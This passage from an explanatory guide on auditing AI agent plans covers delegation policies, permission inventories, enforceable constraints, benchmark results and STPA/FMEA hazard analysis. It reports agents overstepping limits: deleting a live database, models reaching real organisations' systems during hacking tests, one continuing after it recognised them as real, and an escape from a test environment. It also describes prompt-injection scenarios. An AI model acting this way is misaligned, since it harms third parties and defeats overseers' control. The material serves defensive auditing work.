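Read literally, the third condition seems to rule out the discharge agent, which Arora and colleagues themselves call safety-critical, with direct consequences for patients if any part of it exceeds its limits. Their worked record has no entries for the disqualifying conditions, so it does not explain why the agent is not disqualified. The most charitable explanation is that the condition covers only what the agent does by itself, and a clinician takes the dangerous steps. That rule is reasonable, but two auditors could easily read the current wording differently and reach opposite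 verdicts on the same hospital.

### What the agent may do by itself

Once a team has justified an agent, it writes the Agentic Delegation Policy, which has six parts.

| Part | What the team must decide | Example from the discharge agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, the measure of success and when to stop | Stop if information is still missing from the patient's chart after two hours |
| Authority | What the agent may do, and with how much oversight | Never sign a discharge order |
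| Information and memory | Which sources to trust; what to keep, and for how long | Delete the notes when the patient's episode of care closes |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate | Send conflicts between the smaller agents to a clinician |
| Assurance | What to monitor, log and test | Log every access to data; test whether hidden instructions in a discharge note can mislead the agent |
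| Evolution | What happens when the model, tools or rules change | Repeat the tests of the agent's limits after a model upgrade, and get clinical sign-off |

The authority part sorts actions into three tiers. In the autonomous tier, the agent acts without review. The discharge agent, for example, may read the chart, compare lists of medicines and look up schedules. In the advisory tier, the agent may propose an action but a person must approve it, so the discharge agent drafts the discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. In the prohibited tier are actions the agent may never take, whatever instructions it receives. The discharge agent may not sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or change standing medication orders.

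Arora and colleagues also fill in a policy for the code review agent for comparison, although a rejected system would not normally get one. That agent could read code changes freely and propose comments, but never merge a change into the product. The length of a policy should depend on the risk, so a tool for developers needs a much shorter one than a hospital system.

The tiers make some gaps easy to find by comparing the discharge agent's tasks with its permissions. One of the agent's components deals with insurers' authorisation portals and outpatient booking systems. The example lets it look up schedules, but no tier covers booking an appointment or submitting a request to an insurer. An engineer might assume that the agent may do these things because they seem to be the component's job, while a hospital manager might assume the opposite. A rule prohibiting anything unlisted would settle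 it. The coordination entry has a smaller gap of the same type, because it has the agent escalate a conflict "after N attempts" without specifying N. These are illustrations in a short paper, and a real team would presumably fill in the missing details.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners, one from healthcare and one who had worked on agents in business, and their comments shaped the criteria and the tiers. Nobody has yet validated either document on a real system, and the researchers describe such validation as the immediate next step. Both examples are clear cases, since one meets every criterion and the other fails most of them. Neither shows how the record would work for a task that meets four criteria, or for one that meets all but the limit on harm.

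A finished policy still has to be enforced, which is a question about constraints. The policy also deals almost entirely with permission. Arora and colleagues treat regulatory compliance as a separate concern and leave accountability for future research, so a team could complete both documents for a system that its organisation had no legal power to run.

### Robodebt: a legal basis that was missing

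Australia ran such a system for years. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed a proposal to recover supposed overpayments made to welfare recipients since the 2010–11 financial year. The Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, and it began that year.

The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's income for a tax year evenly over its fortnights. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have been earning while she claimed. The calculation is simple arithmetic and needs no AI. The commission found that averaging did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income.

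An auditor would have asked which provision let the department calculate a debt from a person's average income. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in an Australian law journal, the earliest version of the proposal was an internal minute of June 2014 that did not identify legislation as a barrier. An auditor who read only that minute would have found the legal authority missing.

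But people in government soon knew the answer. In November 2014, lawyers for a second department, the Department of Social Services, told it that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The commissioner found no evidence that the department passed this advice on at the time, but in January and February 2015 it explicitly raised the need for legislative change with Human Services. Human Services then prepared a minute, quoted in James Cook University's slides *Justice for Robodebt*, that mentioned savings of $1.2 billion and recorded the other department's advice that the scheme would need a change in the law.

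*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that an assistant director at Human Services was uneasy in 2014 because nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". A director shared her reservations but felt time pressure to push the proposal forward.

The scheme went ahead without the change in the law. In September 2017, when people were questioning its legality, the legal team at Social Services sought advice to justify the averaging that the scheme already used, according to Neilson (2023), in *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. The advice it received cited no legislation or case law. In 2019, government lawyers told Human Services that the scheme was probably unlawful, but it continued for months, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). It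 ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful. The scheme had more than 500,000 victims, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked for information about the scheme. According to the *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, one official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or attempted to, partly by leaving the 2014 legal advice out of the reply.

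So the gap was known, and a checklist with the right question on it would not have been enough. Someone could have answered "yes, we have considered the legal position", which was true. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations that would make such an answer harder to give:

- Every new policy proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, separately from any law needed to authorise the spending.
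- Any legal advice on that question should accompany the proposal when it goes to other agencies or to ministers.
- The proposal should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it.
- The government's existing checklist for proposals should make obvious which legal risks the advice covers and who gave it.

The commission also recommended that a department either finalise draft advice within three months or document why it had decided not to.

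An auditor should ask to see the advice itself, rather than accept an assurance that it exists, and check who requested it, when, and what they asked. The 2014 advice answered an open question before the scheme began, while the 2017 advice was written two years into the scheme to support an existing conclusion. An auditor who found the 2014 advice would also have needed the power to hold up the project. That requires a gate, a point at which work may not continue until a named person accepts the audit's result. Even with a gate, holding up the project would have depended on whether that person was willing to give up $1.2 billion in savings.

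### Bridges: a power with too few limits

Unlike the Robodebt scheme, South Wales Police had the legal power to use its system. In the Court of Appeal case *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), both sides accepted that the force could use live facial recognition, but they disagreed about whether its rules for doing so were definite enough.

This system worked differently from the searches of custody photographs that the National Physical Laboratory tested. Cameras on police vehicles or posts scanned the faces of passers-by, and software compared them with a watchlist that the police had compiled for the occasion. If the software found a possible match, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The system immediately deleted the facial data of anyone who did not match. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April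 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said the cameras had caught him twice, once near a shopping street and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition. He argued that the interference with his private life was not "in accordance with the law", as the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The judges agreed, because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

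On the question of who, the force pointed to its privacy impact assessment, which listed people wanted on suspicion of an offence, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people and "other persons where intelligence is required". The judges accepted that the first three categories were objective, but found that the last could cover anyone of interest to the police. The force's later data protection impact assessment left that category out. An auditor who compared the two documents would have found the contradiction without knowing any human rights law.

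The force had even less to offer on where it could use the system. Its assessment stated that it had deployed the system at "all event types", from music and sporting events to indoor arenas. The judges pointed out that this described past deployments without setting any rule about where the police could use the system. As an example of a missing limit, they noted that the documents did not require the police to have reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist would be at the location. An auditor could check compliance with such a requirement, provided the officer recorded the grounds beforehand.

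The force had been precise about other things. Its operating procedure capped a watchlist at 2,000 images and false alerts at one in 1,000, and did not ordinarily allow children on the list. Wherever possible, the "Silver Commander", an officer of a certain rank, was to approve a deployment. It was therefore fairly clear who had authority, but that officer had hardly any criteria to apply. A definition may look complete on authority because it names a responsible person, even when it gives that person little basis for deciding.

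An auditor would have asked whether an officer could learn from these documents that a particular person must not go on the list, or that a particular street was off limits. Anyone who read the documents could have seen that the answer was no.

It is less clear than with Robodebt whether the police knew of the gap and ignored it. Under a national code of practice dating from 2013, operators of surveillance cameras were supposed to have "a clear policy" on whose details went into such a database, and the police had a legal duty to take the code into account. But the code did not specify what the policy should contain, and neither did the guidance on facial recognition that the Surveillance Camera Commissioner published in 2019. That same year, a lower court found that the force's policies, the code and data protection law were sufficient when read together. Nothing in the judgment resembles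 the legal advice of November 2014. The force could apparently say honestly that it had a policy, but the policy didn't settle whose details should go into the database.

The Court of Appeal rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate and called their effect on him negligible. As a remedy, it declared that the force had acted unlawfully, but it declined to write the missing policy. The case is therefore good evidence that a vague scope can make a system unlawful, but not that a better scope would have protected anyone from harm.

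The judges also found that the police could not delegate their duty, as a British public body, to consider whether a policy might discriminate, both before and while carrying it out. The force had never satisfied itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The manufacturer declined, for commercial reasons, to release details of its training data. The judges thought this was understandable but did not excuse the force. The fact that the project was a trial did not excuse it either, because an authority most needs such information during a trial.

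An officer tried to check the system for bias using 290 alerts, and saw none. But he could not know the race or sex of the people who had walked past without causing an alert, because the system had deleted their data to protect their privacy. Someone reading the plans could have foreseen this and asked the force to arrange a separate test before the first deployment. The police are in a better position to ask a supplier to allow such a test before they sign the contract, while they can still choose other software or do without.

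## Capability and constraints: what the system can do and what stops it

The policy for the hospital discharge agent forbids it to sign discharge orders. The login the hospital gives the agent determines whether it could sign one anyway, and the patient record system determines whether anything would stop it. An auditor has to examine the login and the record system separately from the policy, because a team can forbid signing in the policy without changing either.

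A planned system can have too little capability for its task or too much. The housing association's agent, for example, can't book a plumber if it can't see when the plumber is free. Teams tend to discover such gaps without an auditor, though often late, because the system visibly fails. A system has too much capability when its tools, credentials or network access reach beyond the task, as the login that allows payments does. The excess is easy to miss because the system still works.

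*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at PocketOS, a company whose system car-rental businesses relied on. An AI agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it deleted the live database and its backups. The paper attributes this to an instruction that did not confine the agent to staging. But the agent must also have had access to the live database. Without that access, it could not have deleted anything there, however vague the instruction.

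### An inventory of tools and permissions

To find excess capability, an auditor can list every tool, login and network connection in the plan, and write down what the task requires of each and what each would allow. For the housing association's agent, the list might begin like this:

| Planned access | What the task requires | What the access allows | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor database login | Look up contractors and place bookings | Also pay contractors | Too much |
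| Shared mailbox | Read repair requests | Also read complaints and messages about rent | Too much |
| Outgoing email | Reply to tenants | Write to any address | Too much |
| Contractors' calendars | See free times | Nothing, because the plan leaves them out | Too little |

The second column comes from the project's own documents, and the third from the systems the agent will use. The contractor database already exists, so its administrator can look up what the login permits before anyone writes the agent's code. If the database offers no narrower login, the association can put a small program between the agent and the database that passes on only bookings. It can also accept the risk or drop the plan.

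*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) sets out a method for specifying company agents, with some useful checks on access. Testers should use the account that the finished application will use, because an engineer's own account may open more or fewer records. The team records whether each piece of information the agent needs is ready to use, derivable from other data, unavailable or not yet verified. Any item marked "not yet verified" blocks the release. This check would catch the missing calendars. If an agent hands work to a second agent, the second may do only what both the first agent and the original user were allowed to do. Agents and tools that the system creates while running start with no access, because otherwise an agent could end up with permissions that are not in the inventory.

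*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) lists the permissions of an imaginary agent that books travel. It may search for flights and hotels, read the user's calendar, make bookings and charge the user. Nothing on the list looks excessive, but the agent can't cancel anything, so a traveller whose meeting moves will have to undo the booking by hand. The omission may be a deliberate precaution or an oversight, and an auditor would have to ask which.

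### What the model can do with its access

Unlike a login's permissions, a model's ability to recognise a gas leak in a message about a smell of rotten eggs is not something an administrator can look up. If the team has already chosen a model, its earlier test results help, though those tests probably used different tools and instructions. Song also points out that a provider can retire a model version, which may change an agent's behaviour even if the application's code stays the same.

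The auditor can therefore only ask what the team's estimate of the model's capability is based on and which later test will correct it. To be prudent, the team should assume that the model is mediocre when judging whether the system can do its task. But when judging how much damage the system could do, it should assume that the model can use every permission in the inventory, including those nobody expects it to find.

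### Internet access that nobody knew about

An inventory can also be wrong about access. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to find information hidden in a fictional organisation's network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company believed that the test machines had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

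Anthropic discovered this by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. It found six such runs, the earliest from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. Fortune (2026) and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) both relied on Anthropic's disclosure, so the explanation of the cause is still the company's own. Anthropic was in talks with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about an independent review.

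"No internet access" would have looked fine in an inventory, because it was the intended design. An auditor reading the plans could still have asked which of the two firms was responsible for blocking the connection, where the block would be and how anyone would test it. Anthropic says that checking every internet access path before the tests began could have helped reveal the problem sooner. That check requires real machines, so an auditor could not have done it from the documents but could have made it a condition of starting the tests.

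The prompt's sentence about internet access didn't constrain the models either. It falsely described the environment, and nothing else in the prompt limited where the models could look. Anthropic thinks they probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. This is plausible, but the three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and continued. Mythos 5 worked out that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest, an unreleased research model, stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, and considers them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That view is convenient for the company, and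 it fits Opus 4.7 least well.

### What makes a constraint checkable

A checkable constraint has four parts: a condition that someone can observe, a threshold, an enforcement point, and an owner who is responsible for the limit and may change it. The housing association's £500 rule has all four if the booking database enforces it and the repairs manager owns the limit, whereas an instruction to "keep costs reasonable" has none.

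Kumar and Jha, like Song, want teams to write limits in a form that a machine can check. Kumar and Jha call this a specification. Song calls it a behaviour contract, a versioned document that states what an agent must and must not do, and when it must hold back or pass the decision to a person. Each contract covers one consequential decision and gives each rule a permanent number. It also sets an "operating envelope" of limits on time, cost and the number of tool calls. A business owner approves the intended behaviour, and an engineering lead maintains the tests.

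The table divides one limit from each of four systems into the four parts. All four systems are imaginary.

| System | Condition | Threshold | Enforcement point | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing association's agent | An order lacks a manager's approval | £500 | The booking database | The repairs manager |
| Travel agent, from Kumar and Jha | The agent tries to charge the user | An amount for each user, with no figure given | A program that holds the payment until the user confirms it within 60 seconds | Nobody named |
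| Adviser on medicine doses, from Kumar and Jha | The advice conflicts with the patient's allergies or current medicines | Any known conflict | A program that blocks the advice and alerts staff | A clinical safety committee |
| Moderator of product reviews, from Song | A review contains personal data | No breach in any repeated test | A gateway that sends the review to a person | A business role, left unspecified |

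The example travel specification has two gaps that an auditor could find by reading it, and either could cost someone money in a real payment system. First, the list of permissions requires the user to confirm every payment, but a later rule requires confirmation only above the threshold, so two engineers could build different systems from it. Second, the spending limit covers the total for one session, so unless that total carries over, a user who starts a second session might spend the same budget twice.

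Song keeps tool names and settings out of the contract so that engineers can change them without rewriting the rules. The settings are in separate documents that refer to the rules by number. Song has software check that every rule has at least one test. An auditor can similarly go through the rule numbers to find any rule that no setting enforces.

A threshold also needs an instruction for missing data. Song tested this with a small program that divides an electricity demand between two data centres. The demand was 600 kilowatts, one site could supply 400, and the other site's record was missing. An ordinary version of the program treated the missing record as zero and reported a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version written to the contract reported insufficient evidence and named the missing site. When the second site really had no capacity, both versions correctly reported the shortage.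 The program contains no language model, so the test shows that engineers can program the rule, but not that an agent would follow it. The housing association could make the same mistake if its database reads a blank price as £0, because every job without a quotation would then be below the £500 limit.

Song's second case shows why safety limits need their own thresholds. An engineer edits the review moderator's prompt, and the agent's overall pass rate rises from 91.0% to 93.5%. But the agent now approves 3 of the 20 test reviews that contain personal data. Song would block the release, because a safety rule has to hold in every repetition of every test. Song says the example and its figures are invented, but reports having often seen the pattern in practice.

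### When nobody has stated the limit

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when a request is ambiguous or incomplete. It adapted 48 tasks from two earlier collections, including scheduling a meeting across time zones and setting permissions on a shared folder. Each task had a full version, which stated the goal, the context and the constraints, and six versions in which one of these was either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that runs a model and its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

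A run counted as complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps. It counted as compliant if the agent kept to the limits in the full version of the task. Success required both. The last column below gives the share of runs in which the agent asked the user for information or permission.

| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
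| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, while unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0. With the constraints missing, agents finished slightly more tasks than with full instructions, yet none of the 2,880 runs succeeded. A team is more likely to overlook a missing constraint than a missing goal, because the work still gets done on time and may look correct.

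Huang and colleagues got the 4.7% figure by scoring the agents against limits that nobody had told them about. In the full version of the meeting task, the request forbade the agent to open certain protected files, and the tool descriptions included warnings that the tools exposed private information and were not needed. The version with missing constraints left out the ban and the warnings, and included an instruction to use any such material that "appears useful". A conscientious human assistant might well have opened the files too. The result therefore indicates that agents rarely infer unstated limits, at least when the request encourages the opposite, and is not a measure of disobedience.

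Agents requested information in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal but in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints. Their questions went unanswered, so the study estimated how much answers would have helped by replacing each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version. On that estimate, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal and from zero to 3.2% with missing constraints. The 3.2% figure may be too high, because the calculation ignores any violation that the agent committed before it asked.

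How often an agent asked questions depended on the harness. Averaged over the six incomplete versions of the instructions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, against 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. One model, DS-Pro, asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw. Moving from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DS-Pro's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-Sol's by 8.1. GPT-Sol and the related model GPT-Luna were the top two of the five models with full instructions but the bottom two with incomplete ones. A team that picks a model from a published score before choosing a harness therefore has a weak estimate of its capability.

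AM-Bench tests single requests with a limit of five minutes each, not whole system definitions. Huang and colleagues advise users to state constraints first, but they did not test that advice or measure whether an audit would have found the missing limits. The forbidden tools also stayed available in every version. The designer of a real system can remove a tool so that an agent can't misuse it, however vague the request.

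Ji and colleagues found related behaviour in a narrower field. Their test, UnderSpecBench, has 69 types of task in running software, such as deleting an old branch of code or silencing an alert, each based on a real incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behaviour. They worded each instruction in 32 ways, making 2,208 prompts. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared systems. They then tested five combinations of model and harness, none of which needed approval for individual actions.

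When the agent acted, it changed the wrong object, did more than necessary, or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract gives these figures as a share of all runs, but that share is 27.0% to 46.3%. The paper's separate figures for runs without any action are too high to fit either range, so they are best left aside. Two of the three models were small, and better models may make fewer of these errors.

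The main cause was an instruction that didn't make clear which object it meant. When the instruction identified exactly one object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, compared with only 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained and in 64.0% when it would have spread. They also asked more questions as the object became less clear, but hardly more when the stakes rose. This fits the results of AM-Bench. An agent that doesn't know which file to delete has an obvious question to ask the user, but an agent can keep working when a limit is missing, so nothing prompts it to ask. A team therefore can't rely on its agent to report missing limits.

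An auditor could also add a column to the inventory showing whether each permission affects a single object or settings that many systems share, such as traffic routing or alerts. In UnderSpecBench, agents exceeded the intended scope far more often when a tool changed shared settings. The rates were 59.8% and 77.2% for the two groups of tasks that involved such changes, and between 14.4% and 37.6% for the other seven. UnderSpecBench treats the highest figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate because it rests on few tasks.

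### Limits in the prompt and limits outside the model

Writing a limit into the prompt takes the least work, and AM-Bench offers some evidence that it works. In the full versions, agents kept to the written limits in 98.7% of runs, even though they had access to the forbidden tools. But nobody was trying to deceive those agents, and 98.7% is not enough for every purpose. The rate may not carry over to a housing agent that handles 200 requests a week, but if it did, the agent would break a limit two or three times a week.

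A limit enforced outside the model doesn't depend on the model following it. In Song's method, the model proposes an action and separate software decides whether to carry it out. Kumar and Jha divide that decision into three checks. The first is whether the agent has the permission. The second is whether the action satisfies that permission's rules, such as confirmation by the user. The third is whether the action would leave the whole system in a forbidden state, such as total spending above the budget. The travel agent's payment would have to pass all three, whatever the model had read on a hotel's website.

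Software can enforce only what it can recognise, though. Kumar and Jha open with a scenario they invented, in which an assistant prepares client briefings at a financial firm. It reads a news item containing a hidden instruction and drafts an email recommending an urgent transfer of money. A busy manager sends the email after minor edits. Kumar and Jha argue that a short rule barring recommendations to act that derive from the news service's material would have prevented this. They say the rule is enforceable, but it is much harder to enforce than a spending limit. A program can compare two sums of money, but deciding whether a sentence recommends an action, and whether the idea came from the news item, takes judgement, probably from another model that would make mistakes of its own.

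The scenario also had an enforcement point, the manager who reviewed each draft. Human approval becomes a weaker check with repetition. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but a person who nearly always clicks "yes" is likely to read less carefully. An auditor should ask how many approvals a day the plan expects of each person, and whether it reserves approvals for actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo.

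Technical barriers can fail as well. The OpenAI models whose break-in prompted Anthropic's review escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, which no inventory would have listed. For high-risk work, Ji and colleagues recommend several layers: a model trained to hesitate, a harness that makes asking easy, and a block in the operating system that holds when the other two fail. None of these papers measures how much such a combination would help. Kumar and Jha are building a prototype called CARMA for agents that load data into warehouses, but they report no measured results yet.

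At the planning stage, an auditor can at least sort the limits by whether they can be enforced outside the model. The housing association can do this for its limits on payments, network access and outgoing addresses, so a plan that leaves any of these to the prompt has a gap. Recognising a gas leak depends on how the model interprets a tenant's message. The instruction to look for one naturally goes in the prompt, but the plan also needs the weekly staff check and an emergency number that tenants see before they start typing.

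## Consequences: tracing possible harms with hazard analysis

The housing association can put an emergency number on its repairs form only if somebody has thought of gas leaks. People usually look for such dangers by gathering a knowledgeable group and asking what could go wrong, but the answers depend on who attends. A repairs manager will probably mention double bookings, and a lawyer will mention data protection. If nobody thinks of gas leaks, the minutes won't show that they were missed.

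*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the leading AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards. Red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, has a similar limitation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* notes that the value of red teaming varies greatly with the participants' creativity, and that it is hard to tell when they have done enough.

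A set procedure breaks the broad question of what harm a system could cause into many smaller ones, which makes it easier to see which questions nobody has answered. Two teams may still answer them differently. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) note in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* that some of these methods have shown low reliability in healthcare.

### Losses, hazards and control

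System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain why looking for broken parts is not enough, using the Mars Polar Lander as one of their examples. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the spacecraft landed. Sensors in the legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected behaviour, and the fault, as with the Tempe car, was an omission in the requirements, which didn't mention these signals. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

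The hospital discharge agent can illustrate all four steps of STPA. Suppose the hospital wants the coordinating program, which directs the smaller agents, to hold back the patient's draft instructions until a conflict about medicines is resolved. The analysis below follows only this hold.

The first step is to name losses and hazards. A loss is harm to something that a stakeholder values. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. The hospital might start with two of each:

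- Loss 1: a patient dies or suffers an injury.
- Loss 2: someone who needs a hospital bed has to wait for it.
- Hazard 1: a patient leaves with instructions that conflict with the medicines the clinician intends. This can lead to loss 1.
- Hazard 2: a patient who is fit to leave can't, because the instructions aren't ready. This can lead to loss 2.

A team can easily mistake a cause for a hazard. "The medication agent misreads the chart" is a cause of the first hazard, and a team that recorded it as the hazard might overlook other ways for wrong instructions to reach the patient. "Unsafe discharge" is also a poor description of a hazard, because it doesn't specify what would make a discharge unsafe. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, because omissions are harder to spot in a longer list.

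The team then rewrites each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. The first one becomes "the instructions a patient leaves with must agree with the medicines the clinician intends". A second type of constraint covers what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway: "if a patient has left with conflicting instructions, the hospital must find out and contact the patient within four hours". Under STPA, the team does not yet choose an enforcement point for either constraint, because a team that names a solution too early may miss a better one.

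The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom, and what information comes back. Authority runs down the page and information runs up it. In table form, the part around the hold looks like this:

| Controller | What the controller can do | Information the controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Settle a conflict about medicines; approve the draft or send it back | The draft; reports of conflicts |
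| Coordinating program | Hold the draft or release it | The medication agent's comparison of the patient's home and hospital medicines lists; the clinician's decision |
| Drafting agent | Write the instructions and send them to the clinician | The patient's chart; the hold or release |

Sometimes the drawing alone exposes a flaw. Here, the hospital gets no information from a patient who has gone home, so it couldn't meet its own four-hour constraint. It would have to add a way to get this information, perhaps a telephone call the next morning, and change the four-hour constraint too.

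An entry in the middle column means only that the controller can give an order. The later steps cover whether anyone or anything follows it.

### Four ways an action can be unsafe

In the third step, the team considers four ways each action could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give the action when it is needed, or may give it when it should not. It may give the action too early, too late or in the wrong order. It may also stop the action too soon or continue it too long. This fourth possibility applies only to actions that last for a time, such as a hold, and not to a clinician's approval, which happens at a single moment.

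| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The program does not hold the draft when the home and hospital lists conflict | 1 | The program must hold the draft whenever the lists conflict |
| Given when it should not be | The program holds the draft when the lists merely use two names for the same medicine | 2 | The program must not hold a draft over a difference of name alone |
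| Wrong time or order | The program places the hold after the draft has reached the clinician | 1 | The program must finish comparing the lists before the draft goes to the clinician |
| Stopped too soon | The program releases the draft when a clinician has opened the report of the conflict but not settled it | 1 | The program must not release the draft until a clinician has recorded a decision |
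| Continued too long | The program keeps the hold after the clinician has decided | 2 | The program must release the draft within five minutes of the decision |

Every entry states the circumstances, because whether holding a draft is safe depends on them. These must be the actual circumstances, such as "when the lists conflict", rather than what the program's data indicate. The fourth step covers why the data might be wrong.

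A missed hold belongs in the analysis even if the clinician reads every draft. Leveson and Thomas don't accept that kind of check as a reason to leave an entry out, because STPA is a worst-case method. In the worst case, the clinician is approving the fortieth draft of the day and misses the conflict.

They also describe the four types as provably complete. Even if that is right, the types cover only the ways a known action can go wrong, so an action missing from the diagram gets no entry.

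The constraints in the table are in tension. A program that holds the draft at the slightest doubt will satisfy the first constraint but keep breaking the second, and people will wait for beds because drafts were held over brand names. STPA identifies both dangers but doesn't estimate how likely either is, so someone at the hospital still has to decide how cautious the program should be.

### Why the unsafe action might happen

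The fourth step is to find the scenarios that would cause each unsafe action. Leveson and Thomas sort the reasons a controller might go wrong into four groups: the controller itself fails, its decision rule is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, or its information about the situation is wrong. They add a separate set of scenarios in which the controller gives the right order but nothing carries it out properly. For the missed hold, the results might be:

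| Reason | Scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller fails | The program crashes after comparing the lists and before placing the hold | The patient record system must refuse any draft that lacks a completed comparison |
| The decision rule is flawed | The program compares the names of medicines but not the doses | The comparison must cover name, dose and frequency |
| Another controller intervenes | A manager switches off all holds to clear a backlog | Only the chief pharmacist may lift a hold without a clinician's decision, for one patient at a time and with a recorded reason |
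| The information is wrong | The family doctor's list has not arrived, and the program treats the blank as "no medicines" | The program must treat a missing list as a conflict |
| Nothing carries out the order | The program orders the hold, but the drafting agent sends the draft anyway | The patient record system must block a draft with an open conflict, whatever the drafting agent does |

These constraints are more specific than "instructions must agree with the medicines", and several of them specify where they must be enforced. The patient record system has to block the draft if there is a crash or if the drafting agent ignores orders. The hospital therefore needs to know whether the system can do this, and it can ask the supplier before anyone writes the agent's code.

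The manager's scenario involves no technical fault. Because STPA treats people as controllers like any other, it can identify the pressure to empty beds, which a list of software failures probably wouldn't include.

To cover security, the team asks how an attacker could cause each scenario. For example, hidden text in a letter from an outside clinic might lead the medication agent to report that the lists agree. The team then adds the new safeguards to the diagram and repeats the analysis, because safeguards can also fail. A block in the record system, for instance, could refuse every draft during an outage.

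### FMEA and its risk number

Raji and colleagues' internal audit uses Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA). The team lists the ways each part can fail, called failure modes, and adds the effects of each one. It then rates each failure for severity, occurrence and detection.

On the scales in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study that applied FMEA to university exams, each rating runs from 1 to 10. *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic* rates severity from no effect to hazardous and occurrence from almost never to almost certain. The detection scale runs the other way from what one might expect, with 1 for a failure that someone is almost certain to detect and 10 for one that is almost impossible to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number:

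risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and a higher number is supposed to mean a more urgent problem. Here are two possible failures of the discharge agent, with invented ratings:

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The medication agent omits that a clinician stopped a blood thinner | The patient keeps taking it and may bleed to death | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 |
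| The drafting agent uses the old name of the outpatient clinic | The patient has to ask for directions | 2 | 10 | 6 | 120 |

A team that addresses failures in order of score would give these two the same priority. If it acted only on scores above 150, it would address neither.

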